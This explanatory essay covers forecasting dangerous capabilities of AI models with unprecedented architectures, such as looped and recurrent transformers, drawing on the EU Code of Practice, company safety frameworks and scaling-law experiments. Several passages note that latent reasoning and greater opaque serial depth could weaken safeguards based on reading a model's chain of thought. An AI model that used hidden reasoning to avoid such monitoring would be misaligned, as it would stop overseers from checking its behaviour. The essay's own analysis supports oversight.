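# Forecasting Dangerous Capabilities of AI Architectures Without Close Precedent

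## What evaluators are asked to forecast

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could cause severe harm if someone used it, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software or helping to make a biological weapon. Companies and governments employ evaluators to find out which of these abilities a model has. Evaluators mostly test existing models, but sometimes they have to forecast what a planned model may be able to do. They base these forecasts mainly on earlier models. A model's architecture is the fixed plan of its computation, which specifies the operations it performs, their order, and how information passes between them. Forecasting is hardest when the developer changes the architecture, because earlier models may then be poor guides.

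In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (September 2026), Zhang described a language model that carries a running internal state across all the text it reads and writes, and said that its gains in reasoning "remain to be established". A company planning to build it at full size would have no large model of the same kind to test, but might still have to give a regulator a forecast. In the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ask signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must include its assumptions and uncertainties. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in its summary of the code, lists novel architectures among the outside developments that a company must take into account.

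### How a standard language model works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software turns each token into a long list of numbers, and the model transforms these lists in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers using weights, which are values learned in training. Most leading models share one architecture, the transformer (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). For each token, the transformer's characteristic operation, attention, scores how much every other visible token matters and then builds a new list of numbers that takes those tokens into account. Raschka's *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* explains this step in detail.

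One trip through the layers, from the input to a prediction of the next token, is a forward pass. Suppose a transformer has 80 layers. To write an answer of 500 tokens it makes 500 forward passes, and information can go through at most 80 layers in sequence before a token comes out. If a problem needs more sequential steps than that, the model has to write an intermediate result down and read it back in. Developers now train many models to do exactly this. The text a model writes for itself while working on a problem is its chain of thought, and Bengio and colleagues connect it with large recent gains in mathematics, programming and science. It also gives evaluators something to read. (The longest chain of computing steps a model can take without passing through something a human can read is its opaque serial depth, which several newer designs increase.)

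Training begins with the model predicting the next token in an enormous body of text, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how poor the predictions are. For a text of N tokens the usual loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half incurs a loss of about 0.69 on it, and a model that gives it one in a hundred incurs about 4.6. Training compute is the total arithmetic that the developer spends on the process. In the largest training runs it has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, by the account of Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*.

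Forecasters predict loss better than any other quantity, using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its compute, size or training data. But a low loss is not itself a capability. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, developers can predict overall loss before training, but the same kind of extrapolation fails for individual abilities because they can change abruptly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) notes that within a single training run, loss can decline smoothly while an ability appears suddenly. This matters for dangerous capabilities because loss is averaged over ordinary text, very little of which concerns, for example, breaking into a mail server.

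### Designs that depart from the standard transformer

Recurrent networks read a sequence in order and keep a state, a fixed-size block of numbers that summarizes everything read so far. State-space models such as Mamba belong to the same broad family, with an update rule simple enough for developers to train them on many tokens in parallel. They need relatively little compute to process long texts, but The Sequence's *Beyond Transformer* notes that pure state-space models can be poor at copying or looking up exact items.

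A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before producing each token, an arrangement also known as recurrent depth. Forty layers run three times give 120 layers of computation from the stored weights of 40, and *Loopback Transformer* (2026) presents this kind of saving as the benefit of its method. The design reached a wider public through reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses it, the subject of Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

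Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numbers without writing it out as text. Loops and a state that passes from token to token both make more room for it. In Zhang's design, the sequential path after t tokens crosses t × L layers, where L is the number of layers in the recurrent part of the network. With 40 such layers and 1,000 tokens, the path is 40,000 layers long. The length of the path does not show whether a trained model would use it for reasoning.

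A diffusion language model generates text by refining a whole block over several passes instead of producing one token at a time. Its intermediate drafts may be readable, but they don't necessarily resemble a chain of thought.

Some designs keep changing after release. Today's models mostly have frozen weights, but Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its interactions, among the ingredients that researchers are now trying to add. Other designs leave most weights fixed and keep a memory that is not text. Titans, one of the architectures in Apolo's *Beyond Transformers*, has an explicit memory that takes in new information during use. Both kinds of design create a problem for evaluators, because a test measures the model's abilities at the time, and a copy that someone has used for a month may have different ones.

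### Measuring a finished model and forecasting a planned one

Evaluators can test a finished model by setting tasks and counting successes. The main difficulty is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full capabilities through prompting, tools or further training. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. Every such test also relies on assumptions about how well the tasks represent the danger.

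Evaluators cannot test a model that is only planned, so they must forecast its capabilities from a description of the architecture, the compute and data budget, the record of earlier models and perhaps some small trial versions. They can test a half-trained model, but must still forecast what it will be able to do when training is finished. Even with a finished model, they must forecast what it will be able to do with better tools next year.

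The forecast matters in practice because some safeguards must be in place before training ends. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold requires safeguards during development, whatever the company's plans for release. A developer that discovers such a capability only in the final tests has already trained the model without those safeguards. OpenAI acted on this concern in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, was on hold. Meanwhile, staff trained and evaluated at smaller scale to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards.

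A developer can also prepare for dangerous capabilities without forecasting them precisely. In late 2025, OpenAI decided to treat all its future models as if they could reach "High" in cybersecurity, the threshold below Critical. SC Media described that level as the ability to automate cyber operations end to end, or to automate the discovery and exploitation of significant flaws. This policy is prudent, but it doesn't determine which models are dangerous or how much more protection the most dangerous ones need.

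### Architecture, training and tools

Capabilities can jump without a new architecture. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training, which refines a model after its long initial training, and from using more computing power when the model runs. A transformer trained through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought keeps the same architecture but can solve problems its predecessor could not. A curve fitted to models without that training would have missed the change.

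Tools can have a similar effect. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its commands. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) describes computer use, which means operating ordinary programs with a mouse and keyboard, as a fairly new capability that the harness makes possible. An evaluator who tested the model without the harness would not find this ability.

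In offensive hacking, the causes of improved performance are hard to separate. Axios' *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says* reported that GPT-5 scored 27% in an August 2025 capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which players break into prepared systems, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later scored 76%. Fouad Matin of OpenAI pointed to the models' ability to work continuously for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks possible. That endurance could come from better training, a better harness, or a cheaper architecture that lets the model run longer for the same money, and the scores alone do not show which.

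To isolate the effect of an architecture, researchers would have to change only the design and hold training and tools fixed. This is expensive at full scale, and developers have little commercial reason to pay for it. The factors are also not fully independent, because an architecture can affect how a model is trained. In Zhang's model, a state runs through the whole conversation, so during reinforcement learning the training software must rebuild the entire history whenever the weights change. An architecture may therefore affect dangerous capabilities partly by making some kinds of training easier and others harder.

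### What "no close precedent" means

A design has no close precedent for a given capability if evaluators have not tested a model that resembles it in the features that capability depends on. Novelty therefore comes in degrees, and no obvious line separates familiar designs from new ones. In *Hybrid Attention*, Raschka describes Qwen models with three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and considers the ratio more informative than the label "hybrid". *LT2* (2026) combines looping with forms of attention that need less computation, and *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) combines looping with diffusion.

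A model can also lack close precedent because of its size, even when its developer knows the design well from smaller models. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts models using RWKV, a widely used recurrent design, at up to 14 billion weights, while the largest transformers have reached the trillions. An evaluator of a trillion-weight RWKV model would therefore have only much smaller RWKV models as precedents.

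Genewein and colleagues draw a similar-looking distinction, but theirs concerns how foreseeable a design is. They use "evolutions" for changes that a large research community is already pursuing with frontier-scale models, such as recurrence, Mamba and continual learning. "Paradigm shifts" are more dramatic changes, such as entirely new architectures, and they consider it nearly impossible to predict these shifts or their effects. Evaluators usually start after a developer has chosen a design and can describe it, and even an "evolution" can lack a close precedent for them to forecast from.

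How useful an earlier architecture is as a precedent depends on the danger being forecast. For a model built mostly of state-space layers and trained on the usual text, transformers trained on the same text are probably a reasonable precedent for how much published chemistry it has absorbed. They are a much worse precedent for whether it can find one exact password in a long system log, since its fixed-size state may have lost the password by the time the model needs it.

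Samwald and colleagues build the same idea into the European code. A company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model only for a particular risk, so a design could qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, except by a negligible margin or through minor gains that add no material risk. There must also be no known difference between the models, including in architecture, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. Benchmarks can only be run on a working model, so a company cannot complete this comparison from a plan alone.

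### Three ways of making the forecast

Suppose a developer plans a large model on Zhang's pattern, with more training compute than any predecessor, and asks whether it will be able to plan a long cyber operation. OpenAI's highest cyber tier makes the question specific, since it covers a model that can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. Models can already carry out parts of such an operation. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note in the *Singapore Consensus* that new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. But finding a flaw is only one step, and an attacker may have to choose among hundreds of steps and revise the plan when some fail.

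Category-based reasoning infers what a new model can do from what is known of models in the same class. The forecaster might class the planned model with large language models that learned from text and code and can use tools. If the best members of that class can plan operations of a certain length, the forecaster expects the new one to manage at least as much. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a numerical version of this inference. Researchers would first measure on older models how much help each gives to people attempting something harmful, and then fit an equation of the form

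U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ,

where U is the harmful uplift, each BM is a score on a public benchmark, and each β records how far a change in that score went with a change in uplift. For a new minor version they would run only the cheap benchmarks and read off U. Applied to the cyber question, the method would need benchmark scores from the new model or a small version of it, and it would assume that the old values of β still hold.

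Trend extrapolation extends a curve fitted to earlier models. Suppose the longest cyber task that models complete half the time now takes a human expert eight hours, and that this length has doubled every six months. The curve would reach 32 hours in one year. A forecaster can also plot performance against compute instead of time. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly growth factors for computing power per dollar (1.5), spending (2.5) and algorithmic efficiency (3) to get 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". To include a new architecture in such a forecast, the forecaster expresses its benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If looping halved the compute needed for a given score, the forecaster would move the planned model along the curve as though it had twice the compute.

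An explanatory forecast is a prediction derived from an account of how the design produces its behaviour. The forecaster starts with what the operation requires the attacker to do, which is to remember which machines and passwords it has obtained, reason several moves ahead, and notice when a step has failed. The forecaster then looks for parts of the design that could do this. In the planned model a state passes through every token, so a plan could in principle persist and develop without appearing in the text. The output part of the network attends directly only to its own recent steps, though it can consult a separate memory of the whole input. The forecaster might therefore predict that the model will beat an ordinary transformer of equal compute on tasks with many dependent steps, but gain little on tasks that mostly require recall. Researchers could check both predictions on a small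 version before anyone trains the large one.

In practice forecasters mix these methods. Drawing a trend line requires deciding which past models belong on it, which is a judgement about categories. Forecasters who put the new model in a class usually have some idea, often unstated, of why the members of that class behave alike.

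## Judging a new design by the models it resembles

Psychologists studied category-based reasoning in people long before evaluators applied it to AI models. In 1990, Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues, in *Category-based induction*, examined arguments that carry a property from known cases to a new one, such as "robins have this enzyme, so sparrows have it too". They proposed that such an argument is more convincing when the known cases resemble the new one, and when they cover the category well, so that few of its members are far from a known case. Their similarity-coverage model combines these two parts as a weighted average:

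strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage.

Similarity is the resemblance between the new case and the known case closest to it. Coverage is calculated over the smallest category that includes both the known cases and the new one. It is the average resemblance between each member of that category and the known case closest to that member. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and varies from person to person.

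Coverage, or how well the examples represent a category, explains some judgements that resemblance alone would not. People find a conclusion about all mammals more convincing when the evidence comes from hippopotamuses and hamsters than from hippopotamuses and rhinoceroses, because hippopotamuses and hamsters cover more of the category. An extra example can also weaken an argument. People judge "flies have it, so bees have it" to be stronger than "flies and orangutans have it, so bees have it", because adding orangutans widens the category from insects to animals, and two species cover that larger category poorly.

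The same arithmetic works for AI models. Suppose there are five kinds of large language model, and evaluators have tested only a standard transformer. On an invented scale from 0 to 1, the standard transformer resembles itself at 1, a mixture-of-experts transformer (which uses only some of its weights for each token) at 0.9, a looped transformer at 0.6, a state-space model at 0.4 and a diffusion model at 0.3. The coverage is the average, 0.64. With α at one half, an inference to the looped model has a strength of 0.62. Testing fifty transformers would give hardly more support than testing one, and testing a mixture-of-experts transformer as well would raise the strength only to 0.63. Testing a state-space model instead would raise it to 0.68, even if that model resembles the looped one less than the standard transformer does. If two very different designs share an ability, the design probably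 matters little for that ability.

The formula measures how strongly belief in the premises leads people to believe the conclusion, which may still be false. Osherson and colleagues also chose properties that their participants knew little about, so the participants had little besides resemblance to go on. Knowing more about the property changes the inference. Someone who hears that polar bears and penguins share a trait may suspect an adaptation to cold, and then expect it in arctic foxes but not in parrots, even though parrots, like penguins, are birds. *A Relevance Theory of Induction* explains such inferences by what makes the known cases relevant, as an alternative to the similarity-coverage model. A single resemblance score for each pair of models is therefore too crude for an evaluator, since an earlier model can be a good precedent for one danger and a poor one for another.

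### One model, three forecasts

Any model belongs to many classes, and those classes can have very different records. A forecast therefore depends on which class the forecaster chooses, and the records alone do not show which class is right, a difficulty that philosophers of probability call the reference class problem.

Suppose a company plans to build a looped transformer and train it with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. The company's policy requires stricter security for any model likely to succeed half the time on cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 hours. The forecaster can place the model in three classes. All the numbers below are invented.

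| Reference class | Models tested | Median task length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers of this compute | 6 | 8 hours |
| Recurrent networks | 4 | 20 minutes |
| Reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought | 5 | 20 hours |

Only the class of reasoning models puts the planned model over the company's line. The forecaster could try to avoid choosing between classes by using the narrowest one that fits, "looped reasoning models of this compute", but evaluators have tested no such model. Averaging the three medians gives about 9.4 hours, but this figure depends on which classes the forecaster listed. Leaving out the recurrent networks would raise it to 14 hours.

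To choose well among the classes, the forecaster has to ask why each has its record. The four recurrent networks may have scored badly because they were small, or because a fixed-size state lost details that an attacker needs. The planned model is large, and it keeps attention, so it can look back at earlier tokens. It is called "recurrent" because it repeats layers, and it probably doesn't share those networks' weakness, which is a good reason to drop that class. The reasoning models probably owe their results to a kind of training that the new model will also receive, so their record deserves more weight than that of transformers in general. But the forecaster doesn't know whether looping will make that training more or less effective. Each of these steps uses an explanation of past results to decide which comparison to trust, and philosophers of science have tried to state when such a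 step is sound.

### The European rule for similar models

The European Union uses category-based reasoning in a rule. Appendix 2 of the Safety and Security chapter of its Code of Practice lets a company do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The chapter covers systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm to the public from the most capable models. Every company must consider four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

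Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and adds that xAI has signed only the safety chapter. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to enforce the Act's obligations. Its AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'*.

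The comparison begins with a safe reference model. Either its developer placed it on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, or it has passed the Code's full assessment and the AI Office has received the report. The company must also have enough information about the reference model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and affordances, such as its access to tools. Samwald and colleagues assume that a company has this information about its own models. For another developer's model, the company needs everything a full assessment would require, including the weights, so a model that anyone can download may still not qualify. Finally, the company must have no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

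Under the provision for older models, a reference model need not have passed the Code's own assessment. But the new model must also score no higher than its reference. Few frontier companies in late 2026 could therefore use a model from early 2025 as a reference for their newest release.

The new model must then meet the three conditions on risk scenarios, benchmark scores and known differences. A company considers scenarios after a structured search for ways the model could cause harm. It must compare scores on all relevant light-weight benchmarks. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, which rules out easy or outdated tests. For known differences, the Code lists the same features as for the reference model, beginning with "relevant architectural details". The company must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

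When the company compares scores and differences, it has to leave "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty. The Code gives no number for this margin. Its examples of uncertainty are measurement error and missing information about the reference model. They don't include uncertainty about what a new architecture does, although the wording could cover it.

A model that qualifies relieves its developer of several duties:

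- The company need not have independent external evaluators test the model for that risk before release.
- After release, it need not give such evaluators free access to the model, to its chains of thought and to a version with the fewest safeguards.
- It need not send the AI Office an updated report every six months, provided that the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified.
- It need not publish a summary of its report on the model.

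The company must still justify in its report to the AI Office how the model meets each criterion, and describe how the model's architecture differs from that of the company's other models on the market. The Code also refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, but the explicit exemptions mostly concern outsiders and publication, and do not generally release the company from its own evaluations. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

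### The case for sparing near-copies

Companies release many versions of the same model, some only slightly different. Suppose a developer improves a model's Portuguese grammar with a short round of extra training. The two versions have the same architecture, nearly the same training and almost identical weights. A forecaster needs almost no theory of how the model works to expect that its ability to help make a nerve agent has stayed the same, and can run a few benchmarks to check for surprises.

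Fully testing every such version would use up scarce expertise. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. At that rate, one team testing twelve versions a year would need 240 business days, about a working year, and would have little time for unfamiliar designs. The Code's principle of proportionality also supports the exemption, since companies need not repeat assessments that still apply.

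The exemption could let small increases in score add up to a large one. Suppose each of ten successive models scores one point higher than the last, and the company disregards each rise as minor. The tenth model would score nine points above the first. The company may not notice this if it uses each new model as the reference for the next, rather than always comparing new models with the original. The Code requires a reference model to have completed the full assessment, unless it predates the chapter. It does not make clear whether a model that relied on the exemption meets that requirement.

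Under Appendix 2, the company also chooses the reference model, the benchmarks and the width of the margin for the comparison. It must explain its reasoning to the AI Office, but the same exemption can release it from publishing a summary, so outside researchers may have nothing to check. Martino Lena argues that European enforcement still depends partly on companies' own criteria, and that companies need not disclose that they have made decisions about what "safe" means or when to stop testing.

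In 2026 the Commission gave guidance on other parts of the Code but does not appear to have changed or interpreted Appendix 2. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes a workshop where experts from 19 organisations discussed how to score evaluators' skill and independence. A company does not need these evaluators if its model qualifies as similar. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the signatories met the AI Office in July to discuss monitoring after release and clauses that let a company go further when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model.

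### Equal scores and a new architecture

Suppose a company has a standard transformer that qualifies as a safe reference model for cyberattacks. The company then trains a looped transformer on the same data, and both models score 95% on a lightweight benchmark of single hacking steps. The looped model therefore meets the condition on scores, but it is harder to tell whether it meets the condition on known differences.

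The company knows that its engineers changed the architecture, but this rules out the exemption only if the company could reasonably foresee that the change would materially increase the risk. An evaluator who can't explain what looping does would have no specific increase to foresee and might approve the exemption. Another evaluator might reason that the extra passes give the model more opportunity to check an action before taking it. Such a model could at first make mistakes as often as the standard transformer, but correct some of them during a long operation.

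The effect could be large. Suppose an attack has 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and never repairs a mistake completes about 8% of attacks (0.95⁵⁰). If the looped model makes as many mistakes but repairs half of them, it gets each step right 97.5% of the time and completes about 28% (0.975⁵⁰). A benchmark that scores only the first attempt at each step would give the two models the same score. These numbers are invented too, and looping may give no such advantage, but an evaluator has to consider the mechanism to know that a longer test is worth running.

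Explaining how a new design differs from earlier models can also show that the difference is harmless. If engineers rearrange the arithmetic of attention to run faster but give the same outputs, the model will choose the same actions as before. They would still have to consider whether lower running costs let an attacker make more attempts.

For loss of control, the evaluator would ask whether looping gives the same model more room for latent reasoning, which would weaken safeguards that depend on people reading its chain of thought. This could create a materially different risk scenario even if the model is no more skilled than its reference model. The Code lists less legible chains of thought as an example of a change in the risk landscape that the AI Office may need to know about. A company could also report the model's opaque serial depth, which engineers can calculate from the design.

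Because the condition covers only "known" differences, a company could seem to benefit from not investigating. The Code partly prevents this by requiring a company to do open-ended testing as well as run benchmarks, and to foresee what it reasonably can. But a company can investigate in good faith and still find no theory of what its new design does. Its model might then satisfy a literal reading of the condition.

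The Code's purpose supports the opposite conclusion. Its introductory principles call for interpretation in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and stress precaution where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of another part of the Code, interprets the duties of a company's managers in light of the text's ordinary meaning, context and purpose. If the AI Office reads Appendix 2 in the same way, it could refuse the exemption when a company has changed a major part of the architecture and cannot explain the likely effect on the risk. That seems the better reading, since otherwise the least understood designs could be the easiest to exempt.

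### What prompts a new assessment

A company first needs a trigger for comparing a new model with an old one. Early company policies mostly used growth in effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model.

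A new architecture can set off a compute trigger only if the company estimates the architecture's compute-equivalent gain. With physical compute unchanged, a threefold gain from looping would pass OpenAI's old threshold but not Google DeepMind's. If looping improved only long chains of dependent steps and left the loss unchanged, an estimate based on loss would not capture the improvement. OpenAI's mention of an algorithmic breakthrough came closest to referring to architecture directly, but someone still had to recognize the breakthrough.

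Other triggers depend on capability. The original version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined capability levels and the safeguards that each required, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. A later version, now superseded, allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if an assessment showed that the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A capability trigger can therefore cover a strange architecture without naming it, provided that the tests can detect what the architecture changes.

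The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, puts assessment into Risk Reports and sets rules for their scope, timing and external review. One of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the models it covers. This claim is about what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, but it has the same form as an inference about capabilities from resemblance. Anthropic also supports it with evidence from the training processes and an alignment assessment. The report's list of limitations acknowledges that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, but none of its four headings concerns a change of architecture.

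Signatories of the European Code must set their own trigger points for lighter evaluations throughout a model's life. Samwald and colleagues suggest basing these on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power during use, and affordances. Architecture is not among these examples, though a company could add it. Separately, a company must review its whole safety framework when it materially changes how it develops models, if it could reasonably foresee that the change would make a model's risks unacceptable. This duty would cover some new architectures, but again only if their effect on risk is foreseeable.

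The Code's reporting rules mention architecture more directly. A company's report to the AI Office should include whatever the office needs to understand material changes in the risk landscape, such as a summary of any novel architecture that materially improves efficiency or capabilities. This report is due by the time the company releases the model, with a possible delay of up to 15 business days, so the summary may arrive long after the company decided to train the model.

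Companies can also make this comparison routinely. A safety framework template from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists "Similarly safe or safer models" as a step in risk assessment, followed by estimates of when models will reach higher risk tiers. A company that follows this order could ask what an architectural change does before choosing which earlier models to use in the forecast.

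## Experiments that train different architectures side by side

A developer can measure some effects of an architectural change by training small models of the old and new designs under equal conditions and comparing how their losses fall as compute grows. Researchers have done this for looped, recurrent and diffusion models, among others. Their results help forecasters who extrapolate trends judge whether a scaling law fitted to standard transformers still holds, perhaps with an adjustment, for a different architecture.

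### The form of a scaling law

For a single architecture, researchers usually write the law as

L(C) = E + A · C^(−a),

where L is the loss that a model of the best size reaches with training compute C. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer spends, because nobody can predict ordinary text perfectly. The rest, A · C^(−a), is the reducible loss. The coefficient A sets its overall size, and the exponent a sets how quickly it falls. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11%. With 0.06, the cut is about 13%. On a graph with logarithmic axes the reducible loss forms a straight line. A different coefficient moves the line up or down, and a different exponent tilts it.

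To fit the scaling law, researchers choose several compute budgets, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). At each budget they train models of several sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that every run uses the same amount of compute. The loss at each budget is lowest at some middle size, and the researchers fit the law to these lowest points. To compare architectures, they repeat all of these runs for each one.

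If two architectures differ only in their coefficients, the forecaster can measure the gap between them at small scale and apply it at any scale, but if the exponents differ, the gap changes as compute grows.

### How a gain can grow with compute

Suppose the old design has a reducible loss of A · C^(−a) and the new one B · C^(−b). Both predict the same text, so E is the same for both. An old model trained with compute C has the same loss as a new model trained with some other amount, C′, when

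B · C′^(−b) = A · C^(−a).

Solving for C′ gives C′ = (B/A)^(1/b) · C^(a/b). The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′:

gain = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b).

When the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is a constant. When b exceeds a, the gain grows with compute. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.06, the power of C is one sixth, so each millionfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 10. (C here is the old design's compute. A forecaster more often knows the budget of the planned model, and a millionfold rise in that budget multiplies the gain by about 16.)

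A design with the better exponent can still be less efficient at small scale. Suppose that, with these exponents, the gain is 0.5 when C is 10¹⁸ operations, so the new design needs twice as much compute as the old one. When C is 10²⁴, the gain is 5. A forecaster who assumed the gain would stay at 0.5 would underestimate it by a factor of ten and misjudge which design is better.

### LSTMs against transformers

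Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which changes produced this gain. They trained three kinds of model on the same web text: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer with four components reverted to older versions, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is a recurrent design from before the transformer. They tuned the learning rate, which controls the size of training steps, separately for each kind.

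The modern transformer's exponent was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067. To reach a loss 3.4 above the irreducible level, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. At a stricter threshold of 2.5 above the irreducible level, it needed 29 times as much. Extending both lines to the compute developers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times.

Most of the other innovations had little effect on the exponent. The retro transformer's was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. When Gundlach and colleagues tested changes such as new activation functions and optimizers one at a time, most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of 10. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold gain from the LSTM to the modern transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

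Gundlach and colleagues then reconstructed the gain at 2023 compute levels, about 10²² operations. They attributed a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to transformers, and a factor of 3.7 to a later correction in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. The remaining innovations brought the total gain to a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiplying, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

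The largest transformer in these experiments had about 29 million weights, and the largest LSTM about 20 million. Training a transformer of that size on 40 tokens per weight, as the experiments did, takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure extrapolates the lines to more than 60,000 times as much compute. Over that range, small errors in the exponents become large errors in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. They acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might scale better, since researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well. The rise from 7.9 to 29 is much firmer evidence than the 352 because it lies within the measured range.

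If much of the gain depends on compute, forecasters should also be careful with yearly rates of algorithmic progress, like the threefold rate that Genewein and colleagues use. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers. A yearly rate may therefore partly reflect growth in spending, and would not carry over to a new architecture whose gains don't depend on scale in the same way.

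### Ten architectures in 2022

An earlier and broader experiment also found that rankings change with scale. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, from 15 million to 40 billion weights, and then trained them further on language tasks. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, competed well with the standard transformer at the smallest sizes but fell behind at larger ones. Between the base and large sizes, the loss-based score of Performer, which uses a cheaper form of attention, fell by only 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the standard transformer. The standard transformer improved most steadily with compute, though it was not the best at every size.

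The Universal Transformer, an early looped design, did moderately well. Its fitted slope for loss against compute was 0.50, close to the standard transformer's 0.54, but its slope for accuracy on the language tasks was 0.20, compared with 0.28. Tay and colleagues first tried to scale it by adding loops, but the extra compute brought no improvement, so they made its layers wider instead. At the base size, it used nearly twice as much computation per forward pass as the standard transformer and still had a higher loss (1.91, compared with 1.75).

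The same experiment shows that comparing architectures by loss can be misleading. The largest MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention in the part of the model that reads the input, reached the same loss as the large standard transformer, 1.61. But it scored 57.3 on GLUE, a set of language understanding tests, while the transformer scored 86.4.

The slopes are less informative than modern scaling exponents because Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, instead of finding the best size for each compute budget, and tested five or fewer sizes of most designs. They also say they scaled their largest Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, poorly. Some of the differences in slope may therefore come from how they scaled a design rather than from the design itself.

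### Do exponents really differ?

Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that scaling exponents changed little between architectures, and theorists have often attributed the exponent to the training data. If they are right, a forecaster can shift the transformer's scaling curve and use it for most new designs. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly equal exponents for older and newer transformers, which fits this view, but the exponent for their LSTM does not fit it.

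Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) challenged it in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, using much larger models than the LSTM study. Their strongest design starts training with fewer layers and adds copies of its middle layers partway through. Its advantage over a standard transformer rose from 1.30 times at 10¹⁸ operations to 1.55 times at 10²⁰. A smaller change rescales the model's intermediate values between blocks of layers and adds back an earlier block's output. This requires no extra weights and almost no extra compute, and its advantage rose from 1.12 to 1.25 times. Simply making the transformer deeper gave a constant advantage of 1.08 times.

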